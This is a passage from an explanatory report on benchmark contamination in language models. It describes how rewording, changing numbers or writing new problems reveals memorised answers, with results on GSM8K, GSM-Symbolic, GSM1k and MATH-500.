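The study does not adjust for accuracy, which usually rises with size within a series, so it doesn't show that size has an effect of its own. The GSM8K results suggest that much of the benefit of size comes from greater skill, and the audit suggests that even this benefit is hard to see among small models from different developers.

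### Rewritten tests and memorised answers

Accuracy is a useful guide to stability only if it measures skill. A model may score well because its training data contained the test questions and their answers, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 85% of a set of problems by skill and has memorised the answers to 40% of the set. If the answers it has memorised are unrelated to which problems it can solve, memory supplies the answer to 40% of the problems it can't solve, and its score is 85 + 0.4 × 15 = 91%. On new problems of the same difficulty, it would score 85%.

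Researchers can look for such a gap by changing the test, and each kind of change rules out a different kind of memory:

- Rewording a problem defeats a model that has memorised only the exact text. A model that recognises the problem can still repeat the answer.
- Changing the numbers makes a memorised answer wrong. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark from 2024, does this by turning GSM8K problems into templates. Faghih and colleagues cite it as evidence that small changes, or an added clause with no bearing on the answer, can cause large variations in performance.
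- Writing new problems removes the original test altogether. The makers of GSM1k, also from 2024, wrote about a thousand problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models did noticeably worse on them, while the strongest models of the time lost little.

Memorisation is more likely when a model loses much more on the new version than others with the same original score. Effective robustness is based on the same comparison. A lower score alone does not prove that a model has memorised the old version, because the new one may be harder, as ImageNetV2 probably was.

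By that standard, the 2026 results of Faghih and colleagues show no obvious case of memorisation on GSM8K. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points when the researchers averaged accuracy over the different wordings. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% on the original wording to 89.7%, but its accuracy was 93.6% when they took its most common result for each problem. If GPT-4.1 had relied on remembering the exact text, it would have failed on most rewordings, and this second figure would also have fallen sharply.

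The remaining loss may come partly from faulty rewordings. Another language model wrote the rewordings, and automatic checks removed those that seemed to change the meaning. People then checked about 1,250 pairs and judged that the two versions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. If 5% of the rewordings changed the meaning, even a model with perfect understanding could lose about 5 points.

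On MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, the changes ranged from a gain of 3.2 points to a loss of 7.3. The researchers used only 152 of these problems, so small differences between models mean little.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that contamination is unlikely to explain their results, because no single setting stood out as easier than the others. That check is weak, since their paraphrases changed only the template around each question. A model that had memorised a question could answer it correctly in all 24 settings, which would make it look both skilled and consistent.

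Rewording GSM8K problems cannot rule out memorised answers, because the numbers stay the same. The models that Faghih and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the best already solve about 94% of the original problems, which leaves little room to tell stronger models apart. To test a newer model, a developer would need harder problems that were still unpublished when its training data were collected.
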